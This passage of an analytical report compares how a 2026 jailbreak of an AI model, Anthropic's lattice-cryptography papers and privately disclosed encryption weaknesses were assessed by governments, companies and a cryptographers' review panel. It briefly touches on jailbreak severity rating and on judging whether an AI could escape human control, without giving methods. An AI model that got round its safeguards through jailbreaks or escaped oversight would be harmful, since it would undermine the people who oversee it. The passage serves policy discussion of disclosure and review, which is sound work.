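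*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was proposing a CVSS-style system that would rate jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The system was still a proposal five months after the export order. Its criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the forum, so it probably descends from the July draft.

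### HAWK and the lattice results

Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed a different kind of flaw with much less trouble. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

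Cryptographers already measured severity in bits, so nobody argued about it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it embarrassed its designers a little but did not affect any users.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned standards that people use. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs digital messages. NIST, the US standards agency, chose both to withstand quantum computers. Their security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is extremely hard when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use module lattices, which consist of blocks with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the standards efficient but might also help an attacker.

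One of Anthropic's four papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. If *n* is the block size and the number of blocks stays fixed, its running time grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, which equals 2 to the power (log *n*)² when logarithms are to base 2. Cryptographers had believed that attacks took exponential time, roughly 2 to the power *n*. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent in the old estimate but raises the exponent in the new one only from 64 to 81. Bigger blocks would therefore add much less security than designers had thought.

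The constants matter a great deal, though. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which makes the new attack much slower. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of either standard. The smallest version of ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, so older attacks remain much faster than the new one, and even they are too slow to be practical. The other three papers supported the security of lattices without the extra structure.

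### The cryptographers' panel

The estimate of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ came from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG has 21 members, all but two of whom list a university or public research institute as an affiliation. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and several leading specialists in lattices, such as Chris Peikert, Daniele Micciancio and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Another member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both of the standards under attack, so he has a stake in them, but few people understand them better. According to CIRG, the members serve in a personal capacity.

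It isn't clear who convened the panel. It became widely known on 29 November when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no explanation on the panel's website of how it chose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic didn't answer his questions. The panel does disclose that Anthropic gave the results to "several of us" on 16 November, so the company chose at least some of its own first reviewers.

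The panel agreed that the new attack was far slower than existing ones against the standards in use. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the systems they would otherwise use much more easily. It also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. NIST had already picked one backup based on different mathematics, and the panel wanted it to standardise more varied designs, even if they were less efficient.

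CIRG expected people to improve the attack soon but said it couldn't predict whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It also couldn't confirm Anthropic's statement that the company had found no better attack for ordinary computers, because readers who can check a proof that an attack works still can't check how hard somebody looked for another one. The panel asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had put into each.

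Others reached the same practical conclusion within days. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that the algorithms "do not break lattice-based cryptography". On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to speed up the transition, starting with their most critical systems. All of these reviewers worked from the same papers, as the signatories of the June letter had all worked from the same few statements. The shared source was much less of a problem here because the cryptographers could check the reasoning themselves and find mistakes. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) also reported that a computer had checked the proofs.

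### Why the second judgment was easier

In November, several members of the panel had the evidence for two weeks before they had to comment publicly. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the US government received the drafts on the same day as the cryptographers. In June, the government acted less than a day after receiving Amazon's report, and about 100 experts took a public position without having read the report.

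More access alone wouldn't have resolved the disagreement in June, because the parties were asking different questions. The government asked whether the safeguards would hold, Anthropic asked whether attackers had gained anything, and Moussouris asked what defenders would lose. The cryptographers all used the same measure, the number of operations an attack requires. An optimist and a pessimist on the panel could accept the same figure for today's attack and still disagree about next year's.

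If Amazon had given three outside experts 48 hours with its report and the draft severity scale, they could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models and would probably have agreed on a low rating. But they couldn't have determined whether a worse jailbreak was about to appear, which worried officials most. At best, they could have rated the known flaw and given separate forecasts of what might follow.

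The cryptographers also faced less time pressure. Fable 5 was already in use, so spending a week studying the report meant accepting a week of possible misuse. The lattice attack, by contrast, could not run on any existing quantum computer, and Anthropic chose the publication date. The panel could recommend continuing a transition that governments had already planned. Agreement might have been harder if the panel had needed to tell banks to shut down a system that night.

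Neither case involved fully independent reviewers. Anthropic picked Moussouris in June and at least some of the cryptographers in November. But in November it then published everything, so people it hadn't picked could check both its work and the panel's.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Quick agreement is also unusually easy in cryptography, because the field has proofs, standards with fixed settings and a long habit of publishing attacks. Nothing comparable exists for judging whether an AI system might escape human control. Anthropic was a party to both cases and supplied much of the public evidence in each. AI safety researchers had no visible part in either the June letter or the November assessment, so the cases provide little evidence about whether the three groups could agree under pressure.

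### The findings that stayed secret

A third episode, in the same week as the lattice assessment, suggests that cryptography's proofs and standards don't guarantee a clear answer. On 2 December three US cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

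Many people confused these discoveries with the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on 5 December that the two were unrelated. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government but didn't publish their methods or identify the affected systems. They said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

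Without the evidence, respected experts gave the public very different impressions. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main kinds of encryption on today's web were affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used system was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Filippo Valsorda tried to infer the answer from the algorithms the NSA's guidance mentioned. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian understood that the cryptographers who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret. He also criticised NIST because its statement seemed to cover only the published lattice work.

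These experts belonged to the same field as the panel and had the same standards to work with, but they lacked the evidence. This supports the idea that access mattered a great deal in November. Secrecy may still have been the right choice, because a working attack on encryption that banks and hospitals use today would be far more dangerous to publish than one that needs a computer nobody has built. But officials outside the small group with access had to choose between rumours, and Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems down.

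He suggested briefing more cryptographers and letting them talk, with NIST speaking for the government. The NSA seemed to be moving the other way. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, by 6 December it had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Such rules might stop a dangerous result from leaking, but they would also let the NSA, whose job includes breaking other countries' codes, decide whether an outside panel sees the next such result.
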